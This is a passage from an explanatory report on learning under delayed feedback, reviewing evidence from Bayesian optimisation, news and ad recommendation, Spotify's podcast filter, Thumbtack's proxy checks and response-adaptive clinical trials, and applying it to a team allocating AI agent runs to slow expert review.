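Most of these simulations use mathematical formulas that return the same value each time a point is tested. Riegler and colleagues' synthetic functions had no noise, so testing a point twice would have added no information. Expert verdicts are much noisier. If two time limits had true pass rates of 0.5 and 0.4, and each received 25 verdicts, the better one would score higher only about three times in four. Repeating a test is then a reasonable way to learn, and a method that forbids repeats, such as local penalization, would probably do worse in expert review than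 it did in these simulations. Kandasamy and colleagues added noise to their test functions, so their results are somewhat more relevant here.

A Gaussian process with a standard smooth model also assumes that results change gradually. If an agent's final checks take three hours, its pass rate might jump once the time limit exceeds three hours. The model would spread that jump over a range of limits, which could lead the team to test several that are too short.

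Test functions also don't depend on who evaluates them. Suppose one panel reviews the four-hour runs and another, which passes ten percentage points more of the same work, reviews the eight-hour runs. The model would attribute the panels' difference to the time limit and rank eight hours first, even if four hours were really five points better. None of the methods for handling pending tests would correct this. The team could avoid it by splitting each test's 25 runs between the panels in the same proportion every time.

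## Field evidence from recommendation and advertising

In a simulation, the researcher decides how long each result takes and what the delay depends on. Websites that show advertisements, news or podcasts have to work with the delays their users produce. These sites also make millions of decisions, so they can detect differences between methods that are too small for a review team with 2,000 runs to detect.

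### Choosing while updates are late

Chapelle and Li, two researchers at Yahoo, compared Thompson sampling with UCB when the learner received feedback only at intervals, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling* (2011). They began with a simulated news site that picks one of ten articles for each visitor. About once every 1,000 visits, a new article replaces one of the ten. The table gives the total regret over a million visits, averaged over 100 repetitions.

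| Visits between updates | UCB | Thompson sampling | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24,145 | 9,105 | 2.65 |
| 32 | 28,148 | 9,451 | 2.98 |
| 100 | 37,141 | 11,550 | 3.22 |
| 1,000 | 226,220 | 59,256 | 3.82 |

UCB had more than twice the regret of Thompson sampling even with immediate feedback, so delay explains only part of the difference. Delay widens the gap because Thompson sampling keeps varying its choices between updates, while UCB repeats the same choice even if it is a mistake.

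An article in this simulation lasts about 10,000 visits. Compared with updating after every visit, updating every 32 visits raised Thompson sampling's regret by only 4 percent, but updating every 1,000 visits, about a tenth of an article's lifetime, made it 6.5 times as high.

Chapelle and Li then used a log of 34 million visits to Yahoo's front page in June 2009. For each visit, the site had picked an article at random from a pool of about 20. To test an algorithm, they replayed the log and counted only the visits where the algorithm chose the article that the visitor had seen. With 20 articles, that leaves about 1.7 million visits. UCB did well with updates every 10 minutes, but its click rate fell significantly as the interval grew to 30 and 60 minutes. With hourly updates, Thompson sampling did significantly better than the other methods.

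In a third test, on real advertisements with simulated clicks and hourly updates, the two methods were closer. Thompson sampling had a click-rate regret of 3.7 percent at its best setting and UCB 4.1 percent. A greedy rule that always showed the ad with the highest predicted click rate had 5.0 percent, and random choice had 32 percent. Chapelle and Li suggest that the greedy rule did so well because users and pages kept changing, which led it to try different ads without deliberate exploration.

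Thompson sampling's advantage seems to depend on making many decisions between updates. When Riegler and colleagues simulated tuning with each result arriving before the next choice, ordinary UCB did better than Thompson sampling. The review queue is more like the news site, since the team makes 20 choices between one day's verdicts and the next.

### Sales that take up to a month

Clicks usually come within minutes, but sales can take much longer. Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) deals with purchases and other conversions that happen up to a month after someone sees an ad. An advertiser that counts everyone who hasn't bought yet as a lost sale will underestimate the conversion rate, but waiting a month to be certain leaves its model a month out of date.

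Chapelle's solution was to add a second model that predicts how long a conversion would take. Suppose the first model gives a user probability p of buying, and the second gives probability w that a purchase would take longer than the time that has already passed. The chance that a user who has not bought yet will still do so is then

p · w / (1 − p + p · w).

Suppose a user has a 10 percent chance of buying, and delays follow an exponential distribution with a mean of five days. After one day without a purchase, the chance that the user will still buy is 8.3 percent, so one day of waiting is only weak evidence against a sale. After 15 days the chance is about 0.6 percent, and the model can treat the user as someone who won't buy. Vernade and colleagues later built their bandit model of delayed conversions on this framework.

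Chapelle tested the method on traffic logs from the advertising company Criteo, and Tien (2014) announced in *Criteo releases its first public dataset* that anyone could download them. In 2026, Gaikwad analysed about 16 million clicks from these logs and found that the absence of an early purchase is quite informative. Knowing whether a user had bought within 12 hours removed about 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether they would buy within 30 days.

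Gaikwad also trained a classifier that treated every sale outside a short window as no sale. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random buyer above a random non-buyer, was only about 2 points (0.02) below that of a classifier trained on the eventual outcomes. But AUROC measures only the order of the predictions, so a classifier can rank users well and still predict far too few sales, which would lead an advertiser to bid too little.

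Later work has mostly relaxed Chapelle's assumptions about delay. *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (2018) dropped the assumption that delays follow an exponential distribution. In *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* (2021), Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues at Google reported that delays differ between advertisers, often fit no standard distribution and can change over time. If experts vary as much as advertisers, a review team would need to fit a separate delay curve for each panel and keep updating it.

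Twitter put some of these corrections into a live system. It trained its advertising models continuously because even a five-minute delay in updating them could do serious damage. It therefore had to count each ad as unclicked at first and correct the record if a click came. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (Ktena et al., 2019) compared five ways of training on such data, including Chapelle's, and tested the best ones in online experiments. According to the company's *Improving engagement on digital ads with delayed feedback* (2019), the new approach significantly improved both predictions and revenue over the uncorrected method. But one of the methods tested online broke down after two days of live training, although tests on stored data had shown no sign of the problem.

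*Adaptive Experimentation with Delayed Binary Feedback* (2022) combines delay correction with Thompson sampling. Its algorithm estimates the eventual conversion rate and the delay while an experiment is running, and bases its random draws on the corrected rates. The method in *Addressing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Influence Functions* (Ding, Fang and colleagues, 2025) estimates how each late conversion would have changed the model, then adjusts the model directly to avoid retraining it from scratch. It beat earlier methods on benchmark datasets.

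### Spotify's 60-day target

Until a sale happens, an advertiser knows only that it hasn't happened yet. Spotify, by contrast, gets new information every day. When it recommends a new podcast, it wants people to keep listening, which Zhang and colleagues measured as the number of days on which someone played the show in the 60 days after discovering it. The show is at least two months old before this number is known for any listener.

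Their system keeps a set of beliefs about each show, which it updates with a Bayesian filter:

1. For each show, the filter tracks 60 unknown averages, one for each day after discovery. Each is the share of listeners who play the show on that day.
2. Before anyone hears a new show, the filter starts from the averages of past shows and the correlations between days.
3. Each day brings data from listeners at different stages. People who discovered the show yesterday reveal something about day 2, and people who discovered it ten days ago reveal something about day 11.
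4. The filter then updates all 60 averages, because a show with many listeners on day 11 has probably kept more of them on day 50 too.
5. Thompson sampling draws one plausible set of 60 averages for each show, adds them up, and recommends the show with the highest total.

Zhang and colleagues fitted the starting beliefs to 200 shows from late 2021 and checked them on 200 shows from early 2022. The two sets together had 8.77 million listening histories, with a median of 5,800 per show. After ten days of data, the predictions of 60-day listening were fairly accurate.

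To measure how much partial records help, they defined the value of progressive feedback. Mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The value on day t is

V(t) = I(show's true average reward; all records so far | complete 60-day records only).

V is how much the partial records reduce uncertainty about a show beyond what the complete records already do. It is defined as if every past user had been given the show, so it doesn't depend on which algorithm the service uses. A company can estimate V from old data before building anything.

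The expected regret per recommendation on day t is then at most

e^(−V(t)) · v · √(2K log K / (v²/s² + n)),

plus a small rounding term. Here K is the number of shows, v is how much individual listeners vary around a show's average, s is how much the averages vary between shows (both as standard deviations), and n is the number of past recommendations with complete records. Everything after the first factor is the bound for a learner that ignores partial records, and V shrinks it. A V of 0.69 halves the bound. Halving it with complete records alone would take about four times as many, once n is large.

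An early signal must correlate strongly with the final reward to lower the bound much. Suppose the service has no complete records yet, but has so many new listeners that it knows each show's average on one early measure exactly. If that measure has correlation ρ with the final reward across shows, the first factor is √(1 − ρ²). A correlation of 0.5 lowers the bound by only 13 percent, and one of 0.9 lowers it by 56 percent.

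When early signals are useless, the delay adds at most (d/T) · s · √(2 log K) to the average regret per decision. For the review queue, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between sources, this bound comes to about 17 lost passes over the project, close to the 15 the team loses before its first verdict. A perfect early signal would remove this term, but more runs per day wouldn't reduce the average loss from it. The theorem assumes that outcomes are normally distributed and that the starting beliefs are right.

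### From stored histories to a live test

Zhang and colleagues first tested the method offline. Whenever an algorithm recommended one of 200 shows, they drew a real listening history for that show at random.

| Learner | What it learns from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | The full 60 days, immediately | Lowest regret, but impossible in practice |
| Progressive | Each day's listening as it arrives | Slightly more regret than the oracle |
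| Delayed | Complete 60-day records | Began to improve only at day 60 |
| Day-two proxy | Whether the listener came back the next day | Regret kept growing at a steady rate |
| Progressive, without past shows | Each day's listening, with uninformative starting beliefs | About as much regret as the delayed learner |

The last row indicates how much of the benefit comes from past shows. Without them, the filter has the same daily data but no information about how a good second week relates to the second month.

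In another test, the pool held 60 shows and each day a new one replaced the oldest. The progressive learner had less than half the regret of the delayed and day-two learners. Waiting for complete records did not work here, because each show left the pool at about the time its first 60-day records came in. A review team would face the same problem with agents that suppliers replace every few weeks.

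The live A/B test covered hundreds of millions of users over two months. It changed the order of podcasts on a shelf of the app's home page that shows people podcasts they haven't tried. Both versions scored each podcast by multiplying the chance that the user would try it by the number of days they were then expected to listen. The control version estimated the listening days only from people who had discovered the show at least 60 days earlier, and gave every newer show the same default. The new version used the filter to estimate them.

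| Change relative to the control version | Recently released shows | All shows |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations seen | +2.15% | −0.02% |
| Discoveries per recommendation seen | Nearly +30% | Slightly lower |
| Days of listening over 60 days, per recommendation seen | Over +50% | +7% |
| Minutes of listening over 60 days, per recommendation seen | Over +50% | Over +10% |

These effects are very large for a mature product, and Spotify then used the method for all its users. The system showed new podcasts about as often as before but picked better ones, moving recommendations away from the half that listeners tended to abandon.

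The test doesn't show that Thompson sampling works, because neither version used it. Both ranked shows by their best estimates, with no deliberate exploration. They could manage without exploration because people also find podcasts by searching or in other parts of the app, and the models learned from those discoveries too. A review team gets no such data about a source it has stopped using. The control version was also a weak baseline for new shows, since it had no information about how well they retained listeners. A simpler method, such as scaling up the first ten days of listening, might have achieved much of the same gain.

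### When the proxy points the wrong way

Companies without Spotify's records often choose one fast signal and optimise that. Thumbtack, an online marketplace for hiring local professionals, did this with push notifications. It wanted an algorithm to learn which of about five messages to send to each user. The company cared most about conversions within 30 days, but these came far too late to guide an algorithm that learns as messages go out, so it trained on a same-day signal.

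Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, set out five checks for such a proxy. All of them use a log in which the company sent messages at random:

1. Rank the messages by average proxy and by conversion rate. If the rankings clearly run in opposite directions, reject the proxy.
2. Check whether choosing a message for each user beats sending everyone the same one.
3. Replay the log step by step to see how quickly an algorithm learns from the proxy.
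4. Check whether the log is large enough to detect a realistic improvement. With five messages, a new policy agrees with the log only about a fifth of the time.
5. Add up the waiting time for the proxy, for enough users and for the final outcome. More traffic shortens only the second of these.

The first check is for the surrogate paradox, in which a proxy goes up with the outcome from user to user but down from arm to arm. Lee and colleagues created an example with true conversion rates between 0.10 and 0.30. Their proxy was the true outcome plus some noise and a boost that was largest for the worst message. The boosts in this table are illustrative:

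| Message | Conversion rate | Boost | Average proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| D | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| E | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |

In Lee and colleagues' simulation, users who converted scored a full point higher on average than users who received the same message and didn't convert. The correlation between score and conversion was +0.77 across users, but −1.0 across messages. An algorithm that maximised the score as a proxy for conversion would send everyone message A and get a conversion rate of 0.10, which is 50 percent below random choice and 67 percent below message E. The score fails Prentice's condition for a valid surrogate because users with the same score convert at different rates depending on the message.

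Spotify's filter is partly protected against this because it learns how early listening relates to later listening, separately across shows and across listeners. If past shows with a strong first week had tended to do badly later, the filter would have lowered its estimate for a new show that started well.

Lee and colleagues also produced the paradox with public data on forest types, using a classifier's confidence as the proxy. As they gave rare types increasing weight in training, the policy of choosing the type with the highest confidence went from 50 percent better than the best fixed choice to 83 percent worse. The correlation across types was a better check than the correlation across individual examples because it turned negative sooner, but it was still late. It was +0.21 at a setting where the policy was already 27 percent worse than the best fixed choice.

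### What five messages can show

In Thumbtack's own data, the same-day signal had a correlation of about −0.8 with conversions across messages but a positive one across users. Measuring the signal over a longer window made the correlation across messages positive. This is a good reason to distrust the same-day signal, but the comparison covers only five messages. If the two rankings were unrelated, a correlation of −0.8 or lower would occur about one time in 15. Lee and colleagues therefore call the result directional.

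Lee and colleagues then ran a new test with five messages and a reward chosen with the help of the checks. A one-day signal would again have favoured the wrong messages, including some that ranked in the middle or near the bottom after 25 days. In an exploratory subgroup analysis, the trained policy did 43 percent better than random assignment, but the overall business result was null. They attribute the null result to the messages being too similar for the users who produced most of the conversions. They didn't randomly assign users to the old and new rewards, so nobody knows whether the new one leads to more conversions.

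In a simulation, two proxies identified the same best arm, but one was available for every decision and the other for only a tenth of them. Policies trained on the whole log at once were equally good with either proxy. When the algorithm had to learn as it went, the policy using the more frequent proxy was up to 50 percentage points ahead early on. A review team comparing an automatic test on every run with a quick human check on every tenth run could miss this difference if it looked only at the finished log.

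In another simulation, an algorithm received information about users that had no bearing on which message was best. Its personalised policy still beat random choice by 11.6 percent because it sent the better messages more often. It had no advantage over always sending the best single message, which is the proper comparison.

### How much history a review team would need

Most of these results come from companies describing their own systems, and outsiders can't check them. Spotify reports percentage changes, and Thumbtack withholds its volumes. The Criteo logs are valuable partly because anyone can rerun an analysis on them. Companies have little reason to publish failed projects (Thumbtack's null result is a rare exception), so the typical gain is probably smaller than the published ones.

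The larger obstacle for expert review is how much past data these methods use. Spotify learned how early listening predicts later listening from 200 past shows, most of them with thousands of listeners. A review team may have tried only a handful of sources, with a few dozen verdicts on each. Noise in so few verdicts could easily mislead the team about whether an early signal ranks sources correctly.

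Suppose the review-queue team had an early signal that matched the four sources' true pass rates exactly. With 50 verdicts on each source, the signal would still correlate negatively with the observed pass rates about 11 percent of the time, and Thumbtack's first check might then lead the team to reject a perfect signal. With 250 verdicts on each source, the correlation would be negative only about 0.3 percent of the time. But if the team divided its runs evenly, it wouldn't have that many verdicts until day 60 of the 100-day project.

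## Evidence from clinical trials with delayed outcomes

Clinical trials resemble expert review more than websites do because their outcomes are slow and costly. In most trials, a patient's chance of receiving each treatment stays the same throughout. With response-adaptive randomization, later patients are more likely to receive the treatment that has done better so far. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (Robertson, Lee and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea to a 1933 paper by William Thompson, the source of Thompson sampling. Many websites now use Thompson sampling, but few trials use response-adaptive randomization, and statisticians still argue about whether more should.

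### The play-the-winner urn

Wei and Durham's randomized play-the-winner rule, from 1978, decides each patient's treatment by drawing a ball from an urn:

1. The urn starts with a few balls for each treatment, for example one for A and one for B.
2. When a patient enrols, the statistician draws a ball, assigns that treatment and puts the ball back.
3. If the treatment succeeds, the statistician adds another ball for it. If it fails, the statistician adds a ball for the other treatment.

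Suppose the first patient gets A and recovers. The urn then holds two balls for A and one for B, so the second patient has a two-thirds chance of getting A. If the second patient gets B and doesn't recover, the urn gains another ball for A, and the third patient's chance of getting A rises to three-quarters.

In the long run, the share of patients who receive A approaches B's failure rate divided by the sum of the two failure rates. With success rates of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, that share is 60 percent. A good bandit algorithm would eventually assign almost every patient to A, but the urn continues to assign about 40 percent to B, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of patients.

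When outcomes lag behind enrolment, the statistician adds each ball to the urn as its outcome comes in. In the extreme case where A always succeeds and B always fails, every outcome adds a ball for A. An average of 2.2 out of 12 patients then get B if each outcome arrives before the next patient enrols, and 3.8 if each arrives only after four more patients have enrolled. But the delay also makes a very lopsided trial less likely, reducing the chance that at most one patient gets B from 32 percent to 5 percent.

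### The ECMO trial

Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues (1985), in *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure*, used an urn design to compare conventional treatment with extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine takes over the work of the heart and lungs. Of 12 newborns with severe respiratory failure, 11 received ECMO and survived, and the one who received conventional treatment died.

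There was a serious ethical case for this design. *Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation and the Play the Winner Rule*, a commentary in the same journal, described conventional randomized trials as costly, cumbersome and, to some observers, ethically less than ideal. Survival figures also gave doctors reason to favour ECMO. For many years, at least 80 percent of infants with one severe form of the condition had died under conventional treatment, but by 1985 several centres were reporting survival rates of 80 percent or better with ECMO.

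The trial was a very weak comparison of the treatments, though. Only one of the 12 infants received conventional treatment, and that infant was the only one who died. Even if the treatments had been equally good, a single death would have had a 1 in 12 chance of being that infant's. If six infants had received each treatment, and only the six on conventional treatment had died, the corresponding chance would have been 1 in 924.

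In *Response-adaptive randomization*, Li-Xin Zhang (2014) mostly blames the small sample and this particular urn, whose results vary a lot and depend heavily on the starting balls. The 32 percent figure above supports that view, since it comes from an urn that works as designed. A later urn, drop-the-loser, approaches the same long-run split with less variation. With success rates of 0.6 and 0.4 and 240 patients, the standard deviation of A's share is about 5.5 percentage points for play-the-winner and 3.2 for drop-the-loser.

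Robertson and colleagues report that the imbalance in the first ECMO trial was one reason for a second, which used fixed randomization. A decade later, doctors still disagreed about how to interpret the evidence, so British researchers ran the *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (1996). By 2000, according to *The Story of ECMO* (2024), ECMO was standard practice for newborns. Urn randomization in the first trial spared 11 infants what was probably the worse treatment, but the result left so much doubt that later trials assigned more infants to that treatment.

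### Trials after ECMO

For about 20 years after the ECMO trial, researchers made little use of adaptive randomization. One exception was a trial of the antidepressant fluoxetine by Tamura and colleagues (1994). They kept the play-the-winner urn but began with ordinary randomization so that the control group wouldn't be too small. They also updated the urn using an early signal of each patient's response, because the outcome they cared about took too long to observe.

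An early signal is safer as a guide to allocation than as a replacement for the outcome. If it misleads, the urn will assign too many patients to the worse treatment, but the final analysis can still compare the treatments on the true outcome. Similarly, a review team could use test-suite results to help decide which source gets the next run, but use only expert verdicts to choose a supplier. The final comparison can be valid even if the signal doesn't meet Prentice's condition, although the signal must rank the sources correctly to improve the allocation.

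Several large trials have since used Bayesian methods similar to Thompson's. In I-SPY 2, a breast cancer trial, researchers calculate each treatment's chance of being best separately for patients with different biological markers, and randomize new patients accordingly. Treatments that do well "graduate" to further testing, others are dropped, and new ones join. REMAP-CAP used adaptive randomization for pneumonia and then extended its design to COVID-19. Robertson and colleagues conclude that such trials show adaptive randomization is practical, at least in cancer research. The trials don't show how much it helped, because it was only one part of each design. In I-SPY 2, the rules for graduating and dropping treatments were arguably more important.

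### When outcomes arrive after recruitment

Adaptive randomization cannot help if a trial assigns every patient a treatment before any outcome is known. Suppose a trial recruits 20 patients at the start of each month and each outcome takes six months to observe. Treatment A succeeds 60 percent of the time and treatment B 40 percent, and the urn used to randomize patients starts with one ball for each treatment.

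No outcome arrives until month seven, so the first 120 patients have an even chance of either treatment. The first month's outcomes then add, on average, 12 balls for A and 8 for B. The urn now holds about 13 balls for A and 9 for B, which raises A's chance to 59 percent. How much this helps depends on how long recruitment continues:

| Months of recruitment | Patients | Outcomes known at the last assignment | Extra patients on A, compared with an even split | Extra successes |
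|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 120 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 240 | 50% | 12 | 2.3 |
| 15 | 300 | 60% | 17 | 3.5 |
| 24 | 480 | 75% | 35 | 7.1 |

If each month's outcomes were known before the next month's patients enrolled, the 12-month trial would put 21 extra patients on A instead of 12. The delay therefore removes almost half of an already small benefit. Recruiting faster would reduce the benefit further. At 40 patients a month, the trial would reach 240 patients in six months, before the first outcome.

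Delay has less effect on statistical power, the chance that a trial detects a real difference. Robertson and colleagues cite simulations of several adaptive designs in which delay had essentially no effect on power when more than 60 percent of outcomes were known by the end of recruitment. If patients enroll at a steady rate and every outcome takes the same time to observe, recruitment must last more than two and a half times that long to meet this condition. For an outcome that takes six months, that is more than 15 months.

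Theorists have also proved that delay stops affecting how patients are split between treatments as a trial grows, provided few enough outcomes are outstanding. Zhang's earlier review, *Adaptive Allocation Theory in Clinical Trials*, explains why. Even without delay, the number of patients on each treatment varies by chance, typically by an amount proportional to √n for n patients. If far fewer than √n outcomes are outstanding, the missing information changes the split by less than chance does. As n grows, the final split and its variability therefore approach the same limits as they would with immediate outcomes.

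The condition is fairly mild. The probability that an outcome is still missing after l more patients have enrolled must fall at least as fast as 1/l², up to a constant. Because the proof only limits how many outcomes are missing, it allows successes to take longer than failures. Any fixed delay meets the condition, since the number of missing outcomes stops growing while √n keeps growing.

A real trial may never get near this limit. In the example, 120 outcomes are always outstanding after the first six months, and √n reaches 120 only after 14,400 patients, or 60 years of recruitment. The review queue has 200 outstanding verdicts, while the square root of its 2,000 runs is about 45. Yet 90 percent of its verdicts are back by the end of the project, compared with 60 percent in the simulations. For a project of this size, the share of verdicts that return in time is a more useful guide than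 the asymptotic theorem.

### Delays that differ between treatments and patients

The standard formulas for splitting patients between treatments do not account for delayed outcomes. *Covariate Adjusted Response Adaptive Design with Delayed Outcomes* (Ma, Wang and Wei, 2025) presents a design that does. A trial in Tanzania, which tested whether cash payments helped people with HIV stay in treatment, motivated the work. The researchers wanted to measure each person's viral load after six months, but some people missed their appointments. Results came back sooner from people who received cash and, within that group, sooner from women than from men.

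For a simulation based on this trial, Ma and colleagues divided recruitment into stages. These are the shares of women's results that would be back by the end of a four-stage trial:

| Stage of enrolment | Women receiving cash | Women not receiving cash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 87% |
| 2 | 86% | 86% |
| 3 | 81% | 65% |
| 4 | 63% | 54% |

A woman in the no-cash group is much less likely to contribute a result if she enrols in the last two stages. The design therefore assigns more women to that group early and fewer later. It sets a separate assignment probability for each remaining stage, based on how much each group's results vary and how many results are expected in time. After each stage, it updates its estimates and recalculates the probabilities for the remaining stages.

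Researchers can't observe delays longer than the trial has lasted so far, so they must make an assumption about them. They could cautiously assume that results still missing at that point will never arrive, or optimistically assume that they will all arrive one stage later.

For women, the variance measure would be 2.95 under the classical formula for maximizing power and 1.62 under a design that accounted for delays known in advance. In simulations where the design had to learn the delays, with 100 people per stage and four, six or eight stages, it estimated the effect of cash more precisely than either the classical formula or equal randomization. Another version, which aimed to reduce treatment failures, also outperformed the alternatives. The 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true effect 94 to 96 percent of the time under each assumption about long delays.

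These results depend on the assumption that delay is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same sex in the same group. That is doubtful here, since people who miss clinic visits may also be missing doses. The simulated trial also had much more time to adapt than the real one. In the simulation, more than half of the results were available by the end of the stage in which the person enrolled, so each stage would have to last at least six months. The real trial recruited from late April to mid-December 2018, so its first six-month results could have arrived only in late October, in time to influence only the last seven weeks of recruitment.

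The method suits a review team that waits longer for verdicts on some sources' runs than on others'. If verdicts take 30 days for one source and 10 days for the rest, the team should test the slow source early, because verdicts on its runs from the last 30 days will come too late to use.

### Using whichever outcome is available

Patients in a cancer trial may have several important outcomes that arrive at different times. *Efficient response-adaptive randomization for multi-arm trials with prioritized composite endpoints* (Mukherjee, 2026) ranks these outcomes by importance and compares every patient on one treatment with every patient on another. Each comparison begins with the most important outcome, such as how long the patient lives without the cancer progressing. If the two patients tie on that outcome or the result isn't yet known, the comparison moves on to whether the tumour shrank,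 and then to side effects. A treatment's net benefit is the share of comparisons it wins minus the share it loses.

Each treatment's target share of patients is proportional to one plus its average net benefit. If three treatments had average net benefits of 0.3, 0 and −0.3, their target shares would be about 43, 33 and 23 percent.

Mukherjee based the simulations on COLUMBUS, a melanoma trial that had divided 577 patients almost equally among three treatments. With no delay, the new design gave the best treatment to 46 percent of patients, compared with 37 percent for an adaptive design that used only tumour response. The new design would have moved about 76 patients to the best treatment. Because the three treatments were similarly safe, it would have spared only two or three patients from having to stop treatment due to side effects.

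Delay made the design less adaptive but didn't stop it from adapting. In simulated trials of 300 patients, the share of patients given the best treatment fell from 43.3 percent when 10 patients enrolled each month to 40.6 percent when 60 did. At the faster rate, recruitment lasted five months, while the median time to progression was between 7 and 15 months. The design could still adapt because the simulation treated tumour response and side effects as known immediately. In a separate test, when tumour response took an average of four months to confirm, the share given the best treatment fell from 41.6 to 39.0 percent.

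Mukherjee also proved that delays don't affect the design in the limit if the delays have a finite mean and are unrelated to outcomes. Time to progression doesn't fit the second condition well, because the outcome determines when it becomes known. The simulations can't show whether delay reduces power, because all the delayed trials had power close to 100 percent and their final analyses waited until every patient had completed the planned follow-up.

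A review team could rank its evidence in the same way, using expert verdicts where it has them and test-suite results where it doesn't. With a ten-day wait for verdicts, most early comparisons would be based on test results, so a source that was good at passing tests but bad at satisfying experts would have a temporary advantage.

### Power and unlucky splits

Critics often object that adaptive randomization reduces a trial's statistical power and may favour the worse treatment. Peter Thall, a statistician at a cancer centre, advises researchers to "Just Say No" to it. In simulations of 200-patient trials, Thall and colleagues found that Thompson sampling had up to a 43 percent chance of assigning over 20 more patients to the worse treatment than to the better one.

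Robertson and colleagues reply that most such criticism comes from tests of Thompson sampling and its close relatives. They compared a wider range of methods in trials where one treatment succeeded 25 percent of the time and the other 35 percent, with no delay in outcomes. In this table, a split is bad if the worse treatment received more patients than the better one, by more than 10 percent of all patients in the trial.

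| Method | Successes among 200 patients | Bad splits | Successes among 654 patients | Bad splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances | 60 | 6.9% | 196 | 0.5% |
| Play-the-winner urn | 61 | 1.1% | 199 | 0.0% |
| Drop-the-loser urn | 61 | 0.0% | 198 | 0.0% |
| Thompson sampling | 65 | 13.7% | 220 | 4.2% |
| Always the better treatment | 70 | 0.0% | 229 | 0.0% |

The urns produce fewer bad splits than Thompson sampling, mainly because they adapt so little. Thompson sampling produces many more successes, and in the larger trials it achieves most of the possible gain, so it is usually the better choice for a team that wants to maximize passes. A trial with equal randomization needs 654 patients to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap of 0.1, which is the same gap as in the review queue.

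The power lost to an uneven split depends on how uneven it is. In a trial of 240 patients with success rates of 0.6 and 0.4, assigning 144 patients to the better treatment and 96 to the other, instead of 120 to each, increases the variance of the estimated difference by only 4 percent. A split of 216 and 24 nearly triples the variance. Some designs therefore use a moderate split to reduce failures while preserving power. In simulations by Rosenberger and Hu, one such design was at least as powerful as equal randomization and had fewer failures in every case.

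The evidence is more mixed for trials with several treatments. In five-arm simulations, Wathen and Thall found that common adaptive methods were much less likely than equal randomization to select a superior treatment. Other researchers found that when only one treatment worked, adaptive methods could outperform designs that randomize equally but drop treatments in stages. Trials can protect statistical power by reserving enough patients for the control group, since every other treatment is compared with it.

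### Changes over time and valid tests

An adaptive trial can also make a change over time look like a treatment effect. Suppose two treatments, A and B, are equally good, but general care improves during the trial and raises the success rate from 40 percent among the first 100 patients to 60 percent among the next 100. The trial splits the first group evenly, then gives A to 80 of the second group because A had early luck. Overall, A succeeds in 52 percent of its patients and B in 46 percent, even though their success rates were equal within each group.

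Villar and colleagues measured this problem in simulated trials of 100 patients, using a test designed to have a 5 percent false positive rate. When the success rate rose by 24 percentage points during the trial, a method that strongly favoured the leading treatment had a false positive rate of nearly 25 percent. The rate for a variant of Thompson sampling was almost 15 percent, up from 9 percent without the trend. A design that aimed for a moderate split between treatments stayed just above 5 percent.

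Defenders point out that a trend has to be very large to cause this much trouble. Critics reply that large changes are likely during epidemics and in trials that run for years. Slow outcomes add to the risk because a trial that needs time to adapt has to recruit for longer.

Comparing patients only with others who enrolled at about the same time removes the false difference. A re-randomization test instead keeps the recorded outcomes fixed and repeats the assignment procedure thousands of times to see how often chance alone produces as large a difference. Both methods can reduce power or require more patients.

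Even without a trend, adaptive randomization biases simple averages. If a treatment's early results are worse than its true success rate, it gets fewer patients, so its average is more likely to stay too low. If they are better, it gets more patients, whose results tend to bring the average back down. A method that favours the leader therefore underestimates each treatment's success rate on average. The bias shrinks as a treatment gets more patients. Ordinary tests work well after 50 to 100 patients in many adaptive designs, but not in those that eventually give nearly everyone the same treatment.

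Regulators focus on planning for these problems. According to Mukherjee, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked companies in its 2019 guidance to specify the adaptation rule completely before the trial. It also asked them to simulate the rule under a range of conditions, including no difference between treatments, and to measure any effect on false positives. Mukherjee describes similar expectations in E20, a guideline on adaptive trials from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which coordinates drug regulation across countries. In Mukherjee's reading of E20, response-adaptive randomization in particular needs careful justification by simulation.

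### Applying trial methods to expert review

A review team can use the same arithmetic as a trial to decide whether adapting is worthwhile. If verdicts take ten days, a project lasting ten days or less can't adapt at all, and a 25-day project would have about 60 percent of its verdicts by the end. The 100-day queue leaves plenty of time to adapt.

The team can also protect itself against changes over time by sending at least one run a day from every source. If a panel becomes more lenient in week eight, the team can compare sources within that week instead of crediting the change to the source it is using most. Over 100 days, this would use 300 runs from the three weaker sources and produce 30 fewer passes than always using the best one. That is a large loss if nothing changes, but some of those runs would have gone to exploration anyway.

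The ethical argument for adaptive randomization has no direct equivalent in expert review. A review team doesn't need an agent's consent to assign it a task, and although a failed run wastes money and time, the team can usually give the same task to another source. It can also compare all four sources on the same task, which removes differences in task difficulty, whereas a trial can't observe the same newborn's outcome under both ECMO and conventional care.

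Blinding in expert review is only partly comparable to blinding in trials. In a trial, it can keep patients' and doctors' expectations from affecting the outcome. An agent has no such expectations about its source, but an expert who knows the source of a run may judge it differently. Removing the source's name helps less once the team adapts its allocation. If 80 percent of runs come from one source, an expert who always guesses that source will be right 80 percent of the time. Trials have the same weakness, and Zhang proves that no adaptive design can reduce the long-run rate of correct guesses below the share of the most common treatment.

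False positives also matter less in the queue than in a drug trial. A regulator has to limit them because approving an ineffective drug could harm many future patients. If the team wrongly decides that one of two equally good sources is better, it loses no passes. It would need stricter error control if it planned to publish the ranking or sign a long contract based on it, because the mistake could then affect other buyers or commit the team to paying more for no improvement.

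## Measurements of expert and AI review of agent work

A clinical trial that measures survival at six months has to wait six months for each outcome. The wait in expert review varies with how long a run takes to read and how much other work the experts have. The review queue's ten-day wait was an assumption. Several studies from 2026 measured the reading time, and a simple calculation shows how the rest of the wait can arise.

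### What a reviewer does

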